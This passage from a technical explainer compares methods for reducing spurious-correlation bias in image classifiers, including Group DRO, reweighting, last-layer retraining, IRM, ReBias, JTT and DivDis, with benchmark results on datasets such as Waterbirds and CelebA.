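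On Waterbirds, concepts above the threshold mostly responded to background. Their average correlation with the true background was 0.39, compared with 0.15 for other concepts. On CelebA, concepts above the threshold were only slightly more related to gender than the rest (0.16 compared with 0.12), but suppressing them raised worst-group accuracy by up to 10.4 points, so they influenced the model's errors. A model may therefore rely on more than the cue researchers have labelled.

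The method depends on errors caused by the bias. If the held-out images were all aligned, the background would never mislead the model, and the model's mistakes would reveal little about the background's influence. *CUBIC* (Méndez, Bontempo and colleagues, 2025) needs neither examples on which the classifier fails nor a list of suspected biases. It uses a vision-language model, which connects images with words, to find describable concepts that may sway the classifier.

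*SpurLens* (2025) automates the search for spurious cues in language models that accept images. Its tests on Waterbirds found signs of spurious correlations in every model examined, but according to the paper, such models may make errors because the pasted pictures look artificial rather than because the background is mismatched.

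## Which training methods help when the bias can be labelled or modelled?

A developer who finds that a model relies on the background can change how the model trains. The available methods depend mainly on what the developer can supply. Some methods need bias labels, which record the background of each photograph. Others need only a record of where each photograph came from, or a second model that can use nothing but the bias.

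| Method | What the developer supplies | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting, subsampling | Bias labels for all training examples | How much each example counts |
| Group DRO | Bias labels for all training examples | Groups with a high loss count for more |
| Last-layer retraining | A small held-out set with equal groups | The final layer only |
| Invariant risk minimisation | The source of each training example | A penalty on cues that work differently in different sources |
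| ReBias | A type of model that can use only the bias | A penalty on resembling such a model |
| RUBi, LearnedMixin | A type of model that can use only the bias | The network's outputs during training |

### Making rare groups count for more

Reweighting multiplies each example's loss by a weight inversely proportional to the size of its group. If each aligned group of frog or bird photographs has 475 images and each conflicting group has 25, a conflicting photograph gets 19 times the weight of an aligned one. With two balanced classes, this ratio is ρ/(1 − ρ). After reweighting, each group contributes a quarter of the total weight, so the background rule, which is right on two of the four groups, is no more accurate than chance.

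If training images are reweighted so that every combination of label and bias value has the same total weight, each conflicting image gets (L − 1)·ρ/(1 − ρ) times the weight of an aligned one, where L is the number of labels and of bias values, and ρ is the fraction of images that are aligned. On Biased MNIST at ρ = 0.997, this ratio is about 2,990. The roughly 180 conflicting images would carry 90% of the total weight, and each of the 90 conflicting combinations of digit and colour would depend on about two images.

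Subsampling balances the groups by discarding data. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) defines it as drawing at random from each group as many examples as the smallest group contains, then training in the ordinary way. That leaves 100 of the 1,000 frog and bird photographs, and 224 of the 4,795 in Waterbirds. Compared with reweighting, subsampling reduces precision less than these counts suggest, because reweighting reduces it too. If losses vary equally within each group, the weighted average over all 1,000 photographs is only about as precise as a plain average over 190.

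Subsampling also has an advantage over reweighting when a network can fit every training example. The maximum-margin classifier in the earlier linear example depends only on the hardest photographs, so counting each photograph of a frog in the sky 19 times leaves it unchanged. Subsampling changes the classifier because it removes most of the hard aligned photographs. If one photograph in 100 is hard, a sample of 25 has a 78% chance of containing none.

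*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) showed the difference between the two methods in a simulation with one signal feature, one bias feature and 1,200 noise features. Both methods produced a classifier that used the signal, but with reweighting, worst-group accuracy fell as training went on, so the researchers had to stop training at the right moment.

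### Minimising the loss of the worst group

Reweighting assumes that the smallest groups need the most help. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) instead gives weight to whichever group currently has the highest loss. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, developed the version in common use. For parameters θ and groups g, its objective is

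min over θ of max over g of (average loss on group g).

The largest group loss is also the highest loss that any mixture of the groups can produce, just as worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy. Recomputing every group's loss before each update would be slow, so the algorithm keeps a running weight q for each group and repeats three steps:

1. Pick a group at random, with equal probability, and draw an example from it.
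2. Multiply the group's weight by e^(η·loss), where η is a step size, and rescale all the weights so that they sum to 1.
3. Update the network on that example, scaling the update by the group's new weight.

Suppose η = 0.1 and one of four groups has a loss of 2, while the other three each have a loss of 0.1. If the losses stayed the same, the high-loss group would have 69% of the weight after ten draws from each group.

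Sagawa and colleagues found that this was not enough by itself. A large network can fit every training example, which brings the training loss close to zero in every group, including the worst. Minimising the worst group's loss then produces little further change, even if the network has merely memorised the rare examples. They therefore tried to prevent a perfect fit, either by penalising large weights much more strongly or by stopping training early. The table shows worst-group accuracy on test data.

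| Dataset | Training | ERM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | standard | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| | strong penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| | early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | standard | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| | strong penalty | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| | early stopping | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | standard | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| | early stopping | 66.0% | 77.7% |

Both changes hurt ERM on the two image datasets. A network that cannot fit every example will get some wrong, and minimising the average loss concentrates those errors in the small groups. Group DRO should therefore be compared with the best ERM result on each dataset, and by that measure it gains 26 points on Waterbirds, 47 on CelebA and 12 on MultiNLI. Average accuracy fell slightly. On CelebA, it was 94.8% with standard ERM and 91.8% with Group DRO and early stopping.

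Accuracy also falls more between training and test for small groups. In the Waterbirds network with the strong penalty, it fell 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues proposed adding C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant, so that training lowers the loss further on small groups than on large ones.

### How much of the gain survives tuning?

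Idrissi and colleagues repeated the comparison with 50 random combinations of settings for every method, including ERM, and trained a model five times with each combination. They chose the settings and the stopping point by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with bias labels. The last column below, calculated from the losses they report, shows the average when they chose by ordinary validation accuracy instead.

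| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average | Average, chosen without bias labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% | 57.9% |
| Reweighting by class | 82.9% | 86.1% | 68.0% | 67.5% | 76.2% | 63.1% |
| Reweighting by group | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% | 61.2% |
| Subsampling by group | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% | 68.4% |
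| Group DRO | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% | 65.6% |

With tuning, ERM came within 2 points of Group DRO on Waterbirds and within about 7 on CelebA. Much of the large gap in the 2019 results therefore came from how ERM was trained. Using bias labels in training still added about 5 to 7 points on average, but using them to choose the model helped more. ERM with bias labels only in the validation set averaged 73.5%, while Group DRO with bias labels only in the training set averaged 65.6%.

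Labelling a small validation set may therefore be a better use of effort than labelling the whole training set. Subsampling lost the least when the validation set had no bias labels, and it took 5 minutes per pass through the data, compared with 39 for Group DRO.

Simple balancing is nearly as good as group DRO except on MultiNLI, where group DRO beat reweighting by more than 8 points. The task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither, and the bias is a negation word such as "never" in the second sentence. Group DRO's advantage fits Bell and colleagues' measure K, which was slightly negative for MultiNLI, meaning that giving small groups more weight did not help the worst group. Group DRO can still help in such a case because it weights groups by their losses rather than their sizes.

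### Retraining only the last layer

In most classifiers, many layers turn an image into a list of features, and a final linear layer combines the features into a score for each class. If the features describe both the bird and the background, the bias may come only from how the final layer weights them. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) proposes deep feature reweighting, which trains the network with ERM, freezes everything except the last layer, and retrains that layer on a small held-out set in which the groups are equally common. In the linear frog example, this means keeping the measurements s and b and choosing the weights w_S and w_B again.

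They first tested whether networks learn about birds at all when the background is enough to classify the picture. They trained networks on versions of Waterbirds in which bird type and background were correlated to different degrees, then tested them on ordinary pictures and on birds against a plain grey background.

| Training pictures | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
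|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0.50 | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| ρ = 0.95 | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| ρ = 1 | 38.4% | 94% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Even the network trained at ρ = 1 recognised birds almost perfectly when the background was removed. However, these networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, so they may have learned to recognise birds then.

A second experiment used the same kind of image as Shah and co-authors, with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a harder cue in the bottom half. At ρ = 1 the networks again relied only on the 0 or 1 and got every image in the worst group wrong. Yet when the harder cue was another digit or an item of clothing, a new linear layer could still read it from the networks' features with high accuracy. With cars and trucks, the hardest cue tested, this failed at ρ = 1 but worked at ρ = 0.99. Networks therefore often seem to represent the harder cue without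 using it.

Retraining takes minutes on one graphics processor. Kirichenko and colleagues got clearly worse results when they reused the training examples instead of held-out data, because the network already fits those examples. The method also cannot recover information that the features have lost. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, argue that networks sometimes discard important attributes in their later layers. They selected features from all layers before retraining, which significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

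A good final layer can also make a classifier perform well even when its features still favour the bias. *BiasFlow* (2026) examines new final layers on frozen features. With features from a Group DRO network, worst-group accuracy was only 40.7%, compared with 64.1% when the network's training also regularised the features directly. The original classifier's worst-group accuracy is therefore an unreliable guide for a developer who plans to reuse the network's features for another task.

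### Supplying edited pairs

Some biases are easier to edit than to label. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (Surner, Khelil and Bothmann, 2025) uses pairs of images that differ only in the bias, such as the same bird on land and on water. Each training step has two parts. The first changes the network so that both images in a pair provide the same evidence for each class. The second is an ordinary update, which the method shrinks if the network still answers differently for the two images in too many pairs.

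On a diagonal version of Waterbirds, ERM reached a worst-group accuracy of 37.9%, while the method using paired pictures reached 83.9% with 40 pairs and 86.3% with 124. The best competing method, which uses language to direct the network's attention, reached 56.7%, but it had no access to the pairs. One picture in each pair shows a bird on the "wrong" background, so the pairs supply the conflicting examples that a diagonal dataset lacks. The result is therefore stronger evidence for the value of those examples than for this way of using them.

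On CelebA, where a generative model made the pairs by editing each person's gender, worst-group accuracy was 74.7% with 1,208 pairs. Surner and colleagues compare this with 47.8% for ERM, a figure from earlier work, but Idrissi and colleagues' tuned ERM scored 79.7% on the same task. The CelebA pairs are less precise than the bird pairs because edits to gender also tend to change hairstyle and other features.

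### Comparing several sources

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) needs training data from several sources, or environments, but no bias labels. It looks for features Φ on which one final classifier w is the best possible in every source at once:

minimise Σ R_e(w ∘ Φ) over Φ and w, such that w is optimal for Φ in every source e,

where R_e is the average loss in source e. Solving this exactly is too hard for a deep network, so in practice IRM replaces the condition with a penalty. It multiplies the network's scores by a number w, and adds λ times the square of the derivative of R_e with respect to w, taken at w = 1. The derivative is zero if source e would gain nothing from making all the scores slightly larger or smaller.

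In the Colored MNIST example, shape agrees with the label 75% of the time in both sources, while colour agrees 80% of the time in the first and 90% in the second. A rule that predicts from colour with 85% confidence, the merged rate, is overconfident in the first source and underconfident in the second, so its derivatives are +0.087 and −0.087. A rule that predicts from shape with 75% confidence is calibrated in both sources, so its derivatives are 0. But the colour rule has the lower average loss, 0.42 against 0.56, so the shape rule achieves a lower value of the IRM objective only if λ is above about 19.

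Group DRO with the two sources as its groups would not help here. The colour rule is wrong on 20% of the examples in its worse source, and the shape rule on 25%. Minimising the worst source's loss still favours colour, because each colour usually goes with the same label in both sources. If the groups were combinations of label and colour, the colour rule would be wrong on every example in two of them. So when a comparison reports that Group DRO failed, it matters which groups the researchers used.

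Source tags help only if the link between bias and label varies across enough sources and the link between signal and label does not, and the same holds for IRM. If one source has more labelling errors, for instance, the penalty counts against the signal. Even when these conditions hold, IRM can fail for two other reasons:

- The network fits every training example with high confidence. The derivatives are then close to zero in every source, whichever cue the network uses.
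- The penalty is too weak, or the developer chooses its strength by accuracy on the training sources, which rewards using colour.

That is why, in the tests by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, IRM clearly beat ERM on Colored MNIST only when settings were chosen on the test source. With settings chosen on the training sources, average accuracy over all seven datasets was 66.0% for IRM, 65.5% for Group DRO with sources as groups, and 67.0% for ERM. With settings chosen on the test source, IRM was slightly ahead of ERM (69.2% to 68.9%), but only because of Colored MNIST. On the other six datasets, IRM averaged 69.0% and ERM 70.7%. Most of these datasets contain new image styles or places more than changed correlations, so they are a poor test of what IRM is for, but the results do show that IRM is not a safe default.

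### ReBias: learning to differ from a biased model

Nobody can list every texture in a collection of photographs, let alone label them, but restricting a network to small patches is an easy way to leave it able to use little except texture. *Learning De-biased Representations with Biased Representations* uses this idea in ReBias, a method that trains the main network f to differ from a network g that is biased by design.

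The developer first chooses a class G of biased models. Ideally, G meets two conditions:

- Recall: whatever the joint distribution of bias and input, G contains a model that predicts the bias, so that g(X) ≈ p(B | X).
- Precision: for every g in G, the output g(X) is independent of S given B. Once the bias is known, the output reveals nothing more about the signal.

For coloured digits, G consists of networks whose filters cover a single pixel. For texture, it consists of BagNet-18 networks, in which each feature depends on a patch 43 pixels wide, compared with 435 for the main network, ResNet-18. For videos, it consists of networks that process one frame at a time. In practice, G meets the conditions only roughly. For example, a 43-pixel patch can contain a beak. Bahng and colleagues do not require a perfect G.

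ReBias measures how strongly f and g depend on each other with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). Ordinary covariance detects only linear relations. HSIC first maps both outputs into a much larger space of functions, where covariance can also capture nonlinear relations:

HSIC(U, V) = ‖C_UV‖²,

where C_UV is the covariance operator between the two mapped variables and ‖·‖ is the Hilbert–Schmidt norm, which extends the root of the sum of squared entries of a matrix. With the Gaussian kernels that ReBias uses, HSIC is zero exactly when U and V are independent.

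In practice, the method compares similarities. For a batch of m images, let K_ij be the similarity between f's outputs for images i and j, and L_ij the similarity between g's outputs. After subtracting averages from both, a simple estimate is

HSIC ≈ Σ K_ij · L_ij / (m − 1)², summed over all pairs i, j.

The estimate is high if f and g treat the same pairs of images as alike. Suppose f distinguishes only animals and g only backgrounds, with similarity 1 for the same answer and 0 for different answers. On a batch with one photograph from each of the four groups, the terms cancel and the estimate is 0. (ReBias itself uses a version of the formula that corrects for small batches.)

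The full objective is

min over f of { L(f) + λ · max over g of [ HSIC(f, g) − λ_g · L(g) ] },

where L is the ordinary classification loss, and λ and λ_g are both 1 in the experiments. Training alternates between two updates on every batch:

1. Change f to reduce L(f) + λ·HSIC(f, g).
2. Change g to reduce L(g) − λ_g·HSIC(f, g).

The second update trains g to solve the task while staying as similar to f as its design allows. If g were fixed, f could differ from that one network and still rely on the bias in a slightly altered form. Mucsányi and colleagues describe the process as a chase, which ends when f uses cues that no model in G can use.

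### What independence requires

Bahng and colleagues prove that two linear models, f(x) = Ax + a and g(x) = Bx + b, have independent outputs exactly when AΣBᵀ = 0, where A and B are matrices and the input X is normally distributed with covariance matrix Σ. This holds because AΣBᵀ is the covariance between the outputs, and jointly normal variables are independent exactly when their covariance is zero. If each model has a single output, with weight vectors u and v, the condition becomes uᵀΣv = 0, which means the weight vectors are orthogonal with respect to Σ.

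The condition depends on Σ. Suppose the input consists of a signal s and a bias b, both with variance 1 and with correlation r, and g uses only b. The condition is then r·w_S + w_B = 0. If r = 0, f must ignore the bias, as intended. If r = 0.9, f must give the bias a weight of −0.9 times that of the signal. When frogs mostly appear in swamps, full independence would therefore make the model treat a swamp as evidence against the answer "frog".

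The same difficulty arises without linearity. If f's answers were independent of the background in the frog and bird photographs, they would match the background half the time. f can be right only when its answer matches the background or the photograph is one of the 5% that conflict, so its training accuracy could not exceed 50% + 5% = 55%. On Biased MNIST at ρ = 0.997, the limit is 10.3%. On a batch of two frogs in swamps and two birds in the sky, a perfect animal recogniser gets an HSIC estimate of 0.44 against the background model, the same as if it used the background.

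ReBias networks classified all aligned digits correctly, so they were far from independent of colour, and the penalty must do something weaker than enforce independence. Bahng and colleagues' analysis of nonlinear models offers a plausible explanation. When g represents two images as similar, the penalty pushes f to represent them as different, and vice versa. f can distinguish threes on the same background colour only by using features other than colour. It can then learn, through the classification loss, to use those features to classify the few conflicting digits correctly.

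### Adjusting the outputs instead

RUBi and LearnedMixin also train a biased model alongside the main one, but they change the main network's outputs during training, not its features. LearnedMixin scales the biased model's log-probabilities by a learned weight, adds them to the main network's, and trains the main network on the combined prediction. RUBi multiplies the main network's class scores by a mask computed from the biased model. Both discard the biased model at test time.

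Suppose the weight is fixed at 1, the biased model gives the typical animal for each background a probability of 95%, and the main network has learned nothing yet. The combined prediction then gives the correct animal a probability of 95% on an aligned photograph and 5% on a conflicting one. The gradient of the loss with respect to the score is the remaining error, 0.05 for the aligned photograph and 0.95 for the conflicting one, so the conflicting photograph has 19 times the influence. Reweighting gives the same ratio, but it needs bias labels.

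If the animal's appearance and the background vary independently for a given label, and the classes are balanced, the best main network predicts from appearance alone. This depends on the biased model's confidence matching its accuracy. If the biased model is overconfident, the main network has to compensate by lowering the scores of the labels that the background suggests. This may explain why LearnedMixin's accuracy on aligned digits collapsed on Biased MNIST.

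### What ReBias achieved, and what could be reproduced

*RC2020 Report* repeated the Biased MNIST experiments with the published code. The table gives both studies' unbiased accuracy, averaged over three runs. The reproduction did not cover LearnedMixin.

| ρ | Study | ERM | LearnedMixin | RUBi | ReBias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | original | 10.4% | 12.1% | 13.7% | 22.7% |
| | reproduction | 10.2% | – | 10.4% | 21.1% |
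| 0.997 | original | 33.4% | 50.2% | 43.0% | 64.2% |
| | reproduction | 48.6% | – | 35.5% | 62.0% |
| 0.995 | original | 72.1% | 78.2% | 90.4% | 76.0% |
| | reproduction | 73.0% | – | 65.8% | 75.8% |
| 0.990 | original | 89.1% | 88.3% | 93.6% | 88.1% |
| | reproduction | 88.1% | – | 84.4% | 87.6% |

The reproduction matched ReBias's original results to within about 2 points. ReBias's advantage over ERM at ρ = 0.997 shrank from 31 points to 13 because ERM did better in the reproduction. RUBi was clearly the best method at ρ = 0.995 and 0.990 in the original results, but it was worse than ERM at both in the reproduction. The report does not explain the 25-point gap at 0.995, which is far larger than the spread between runs.

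The reproduction also covered ρ from 0.98 down to 0.85, where ERM was slightly ahead every time. At ρ = 0.95, for instance, ERM scored 96.9% and ReBias 96.5%. ReBias therefore helped on this dataset only when the correlation was extremely strong, because at lower ρ there were enough conflicting digits for ERM to learn the shapes.

The comparison with RUBi and LearnedMixin also uses versions that Bahng and colleagues adapted to images, rather than the methods as published. Both were designed for language tasks, and RUBi specifically for questions about pictures, where a model can often guess the answer from the question alone. According to the reproduction, the LearnedMixin code combined the two models' outputs differently from the original method.

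On nine-class ImageNet, ReBias raised accuracy on the texture-balanced test from ERM's 88.8% to 90.5%. The standard errors were 0.6 and 1.7 points, so the gain could be due to chance. Ordinary accuracy also rose, from 90.8% to 91.9%, which suggests that part of the gain was a general improvement. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that another network had misclassified, accuracy rose from 24.9% to 29.6%. Later, switching the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into updates) from Adam to AdamP improved ReBias's texture-balanced accuracy by nearly 2 points, about as much as ReBias had gained over ERM.

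The reproduction failed on ImageNet. The researchers' hardware limited them to batches of 16 images instead of 128, and ReBias training broke down after the first pass through the data. Bahng and colleagues confirmed that HSIC needs large batches. The failed reproduction neither confirms nor refutes the original result.

In the video experiment, accuracy on mimed actions rose from 18.9% to 22.4%, with standard errors of 0.4 and 1.3 points. The improvement is probably real, but the network still recognised few of the actions, since guessing among the ten classes would give 10%. RUBi and LearnedMixin scored 13.4% and 11.4%. On ordinary videos they scored only 22.4% and 12.3%, compared with 54.5% for ERM, so they had largely failed to learn the task in this setting.

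### Which methods still hold up?

Recent comparisons support methods that use bias labels, but often exaggerate the benefit by using a weak baseline. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* lists ERM at 62.6% on Waterbirds and 47.7% on CelebA. Idrissi and colleagues had reached 85.5% and 79.7% with ERM four years earlier. A new method could beat the weaker baseline by 20 points on either dataset and still do no better than carefully tuned ERM.

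To address this problem, *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) searched for the best settings for every method on every dataset, which took more than 10,000 GPU hours. *Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) instead tried to give each method the same information. Last-layer retraining uses a small balanced dataset, so the study added that dataset to the training data of the methods that would otherwise go without it.

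Stronger pretrained networks have not made ERM sufficient. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) compares training methods on several networks. Methods designed for robustness had worst-group accuracies between 63% and 95%, and ERM reached that range only on Waterbirds with DINOv2, a network pretrained on unlabelled images.

The same study shows how much a method's performance can depend on its settings. AFR, a form of last-layer retraining that needs no bias labels for training, had a worst-group accuracy of 69% to 89% on Waterbirds but 1% to 3% on CelebA with three transformer networks. The researchers traced part of the failure to a setting that nobody had tuned for those networks.

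Tuning is harder when there are many groups. *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025) reports that choosing settings by worst-group accuracy became unreliable as the number of groups grew. In one such case, choosing by ordinary accuracy gave slightly better worst-group accuracy at test time. Averaging over the three worst groups worked better than using only the worst one, probably because one small group gives a noisy score.

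A developer with bias labels can therefore start with subsampling or last-layer retraining, which need little compute and have few settings to tune, and try Group DRO if the worst-performing group is not the smallest. When extremely few examples conflict with the bias, even these methods have little data to learn from. On small datasets of this kind, Delzer and Bender found that methods based on explanations of the model's decisions generally did better than both Group DRO and last-layer retraining.

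The case for the other methods is weaker. IRM does well on Colored MNIST, where Surner and colleagues list it at 66.9% and ERM at 16.1%, but that dataset meets IRM's assumptions by construction. *Deep Attention Reweighting*, the study of hierarchical ambiguity sets, and Delzer and Bender all include Group DRO and last-layer retraining in their comparisons, but none includes ReBias, RUBi or LearnedMixin. How these three methods compare with well-tuned ERM and simple rebalancing is therefore largely untested. They may still be useful when the bias can't be labelled but can be modelled.

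## What can be done when nobody has identified the bias?

A developer who can neither label the bias nor build a model restricted to it has two options. One is to guess which training examples conflict with the bias, usually from an ordinary model's mistakes, and give them more weight. The other is to train several models that fit the training data in different ways, then choose among them using a few labelled examples from the new setting. Both need information from outside the training data. In many published results, researchers got this information from group labels, which they used only to choose hyperparameters.

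### Learning from a biased model's mistakes

Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) found in *Learning from Failure* that a bias did damage only when it was easier to learn than the signal. They trained networks on coloured digits, 99% of which had the colour typical of the digit. Networks trained to name the digit scored 50.3% on evenly mixed colours, compared with 96.4% after training on unbiased data. Networks trained to name the colour, with the digit as the bias, scored 99.97%. When the bias did damage, the loss on examples that fit it soon fell to nearly zero, while the loss on examples that went against it rose at first and fell later.

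Learning from Failure (LfF) uses this difference in timing. It trains two networks side by side:

1. The biased network minimises (1 − p^q)/q, where p is the probability it gives the correct label and q is a setting between 0 and 1. This multiplies each example's usual gradient by p^q. With q = 0.7, an example with p = 0.9 keeps 93% of its gradient and one with p = 0.1 keeps 20%, so the network concentrates on examples it already gets right.
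2. The main network minimises the ordinary loss, with each example weighted by L_B/(L_B + L_M), where L_B is the biased network's loss on that example and L_M is the main network's.

Suppose the main network gives every correct label a probability of 60%, while the biased network gives "frog" 95% for a frog in a swamp and 5% for a frog in the sky. The weights are then 0.09 and 0.85, so the photograph of the frog in the sky counts about nine times as much.

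When 99.5% of the digits were aligned with the bias, LfF raised unbiased accuracy from 35.3% to 63.4%. On small photographs in which the type of image corruption correlated with the class, accuracy rose from 17.9% to 31.7%, still far below the 80.0% reached by a network trained on unbiased data.

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, proposed a simpler procedure, known as JTT:

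1. Train an ordinary network for a limited number of passes through the data, so that it cannot memorise the conflicting examples.
2. Collect the training examples it misclassifies. These form the error set.
3. Train a second network on data in which each example from the error set appears λ times and every other example once.

Just Train Twice (JTT) reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.7% on Waterbirds and 81.1% on CelebA, compared with 72.6% and 47.2% for empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Averaged over four datasets, JTT closed 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ERM and Group DRO, which trains with bias labels. But these ERM figures are low. When Idrissi and colleagues tuned ERM, it came within 1.5 points of JTT on both Waterbirds and CelebA.

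LfF and JTT both assume that a network learns the bias first. If the signal is easier to learn than the bias, the early mistakes are examples on which the signal is unclear or misleading. Giving these examples extra weight can then push the second network towards the bias. EIIL failed on MCOLOR for this reason.

### What else ends up among the mistakes

Liu and colleagues report group shares for Waterbirds that imply an error set of about 260 pictures. Roughly 50 show water birds on land and 70 show land birds on water. More than half, about 135, show water birds on water, where the background agrees with the label.

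These aligned pictures probably enter the set because water birds make up only 23% of the training data, which makes "land bird" a good guess for any picture. Lim and colleagues describe this imbalance as a second shortcut in the dataset. They also warn that their measure for detecting shortcuts can miss one if the network learns another first.

JTT benefits from the accidental mixture in its error set. When Liu and colleagues removed the water birds on water from the set, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%. When they instead replaced each picture in the set with a random one from the same group, accuracy barely changed, at 86%. The method seems to work by changing the balance between groups, and the particular pictures it finds seem to matter little.

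Wrong labels are more harmful. Suppose ten of 1,000 frog and bird photographs have a background typical of the other animal, an annotator mislabels 2% of all the photographs, and the first network relies only on the background. The numbers below are rounded.

| Background | Label | Photographs | In the error set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| typical of the animal | correct | 970 | no |
| typical of the animal | wrong | 20 | yes |
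| untypical of the animal | correct | 10 | yes |

Two thirds of the photographs in the error set are mislabelled, because a frog in a swamp labelled "bird" produces the same mistake as a real bird in a swamp. If every photograph in the error set counts 20 times, the mislabelled photographs' share of the total weight rises from 2% to about 25%. Nam and colleagues compare conflicting examples to mislabelled ones, since networks learn both late in training.

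Hard examples dilute the error set further. If the background is out of focus in another 40 photographs and the network guesses, it will get about 20 of them wrong, and those will be added to the set. Their labels are correct, so the extra weight does less damage, but only ten of the 50 photographs in the set now conflict with the shortcut.

*The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measured how well difficulty scores pick out conflicting examples. It used average precision, which is high when conflicting examples come first in a ranking by difficulty. A score that counts how often a network learns an example and then forgets it had an average precision of 23.9% on Waterbirds, compared with 4.7% for a random order, but on MetaShift, another image dataset, it had 35.9% compared with 30.4%. Scores based on a network's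 final errors or its uncertainty were clearly better than chance on all five datasets shown. Scores that measure how unusual an image's features are performed close to chance on the more realistic datasets. Even when selecting difficult examples produced a less biased training set, the resulting model was not reliably more robust.

### Looking for fragile predictions after training

LfF, JTT and SPARE all depend on the early phase of training, so the developer must know when to look. SPARE, from *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (2023), clusters a network's outputs during the first one or two passes through the data. In *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, Kumar (2026) looks for conflicting examples after training has finished, when the network classifies nearly everything correctly and the loss no longer separates these examples from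 the rest.

The idea is that one shared rule covers the aligned examples, whereas the network has to memorise the conflicting ones individually, which makes its answers on them easier to upset. The procedure is short:

1. Blur every training image by a fixed amount.
2. Flag the images for which blurring changes the trained network's answer.
3. Split each class into flagged and unflagged images, and train a new network with equal total weight on each of the resulting parts.

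On Waterbirds, blurring changed the model's answer for about 70% of the conflicting pictures, but for only 7.3% of land birds on land and 3.5% of water birds on water. Aligned pictures are so numerous, however, that only 169 of the 462 flagged pictures were conflicting. Worst-group accuracy still rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when Kumar balanced the training data using the true group labels.

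Accuracy rose by 23.5 points for water birds on land, but by only 3.2 for land birds on water. The weights may explain the difference. The flagging rates imply that water birds on land went from 1% of the total weight to about 13%, and land birds on water from 4% to about 9%. True labels would give each group 25%.

The answers may change for a reason other than memorisation. Blurring removes the fine detail of a bird but leaves the colour of the water behind it, so a network that uses both cues could switch from "land bird" to "water bird" without having memorised anything. If so, the test works on Waterbirds because the bias survives blurring better than the signal does. If the bias were a thin watermark, blurring would remove it and might change the answers on aligned images instead, so choosing blur would mean guessing what kind of bias is present.

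Kumar reported results from one training run on one dataset, did not vary the amount of blur, and did not compare the method with JTT or competing methods under the same conditions. The result shows that a usable signal can remain after training, but not how often this happens.

### Training models that disagree

None of these methods can work on a diagonal dataset, because it has no conflicting examples, and reweighting the aligned examples does not separate the bias from the signal. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) introduces DivDis, a method that keeps more than one candidate rule and postpones the choice between them.

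It trains one network with several output layers, called heads, and needs unlabelled inputs from the setting where the model will run. Training minimises the sum of three terms:

- each head's ordinary loss on the labelled training data;
- the mutual information between each pair of heads' answers on the unlabelled inputs, multiplied by a constant;
- a penalty, with its own constant, on any head whose answers on the unlabelled inputs depart from the expected label frequencies, so that no head can differ from the others just by giving the same answer every time.

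For two heads that give answers a and b, the mutual information is

I = Σ p(a, b) · ln [ p(a, b) / (p(a) · p(b)) ],

summed over all pairs of answers. It is 0 when one head's answer reveals nothing about the other's. Suppose the unlabelled photographs show frogs and birds evenly mixed over swamps and skies. If one head goes by the animal and the other by the background, all four pairs of answers are equally common and I = 0. If both go by the background, I = ln 2, or about 0.69. A head that always gives the opposite of the background answer would disagree with the background head on every photograph, yet it uses the same cue, and I is again 0.69. This is why Lee and colleagues penalise dependence and do not simply reward disagreement.

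The new inputs are essential because any two accurate heads agree on every example in a diagonal training set, so their predictions cannot be independent there. ReBias ran into a similar conflict because it applied its independence penalty to the biased training data itself. DivDis avoids the conflict only if neither cue predicts the other in the new data. If every new frog were in the sky and every new bird in a swamp, the animal head and the background head would always give opposite predictions, and the penalty would be as large as for two identical heads.

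The next step is to choose a head. DivDis ranks the unlabelled inputs by how much the heads disagree, has a person label the top few, and keeps the head that gets the most right. With two classes and two heads, a single label may be enough, though Lee and colleagues normally used 16. These labels show which cue the developer intended, so the method is consistent with the proof that training data and unlabelled inputs alone cannot show this.

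On a diagonal version of Waterbirds, with two models or heads in each case, the results were:

| Method | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Two ordinary networks | 34.8% |
| Two ordinary networks, better one chosen with labels | 36.0% |
| An earlier diversity method by Teney and co-authors | 33.4% |
| DivDis | 82.4% |

Using labels to choose between the two ordinarily trained networks helped little, presumably because both had learned the background. DivDis with four labelled examples also did better than two methods that used 128. One added the labelled examples to ordinary training, and the other retrained the last layer on them.

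A person can also choose a head without new labels by looking at heatmaps of the image regions each head uses. That person then identifies the bias, but only after the method has isolated it. DivDis doesn't guarantee that any of its heads uses the signal. Two heads may each use a different bias, and the earlier proof about models that disagree without any being accurate also applies here.

### Choosing settings without group labels

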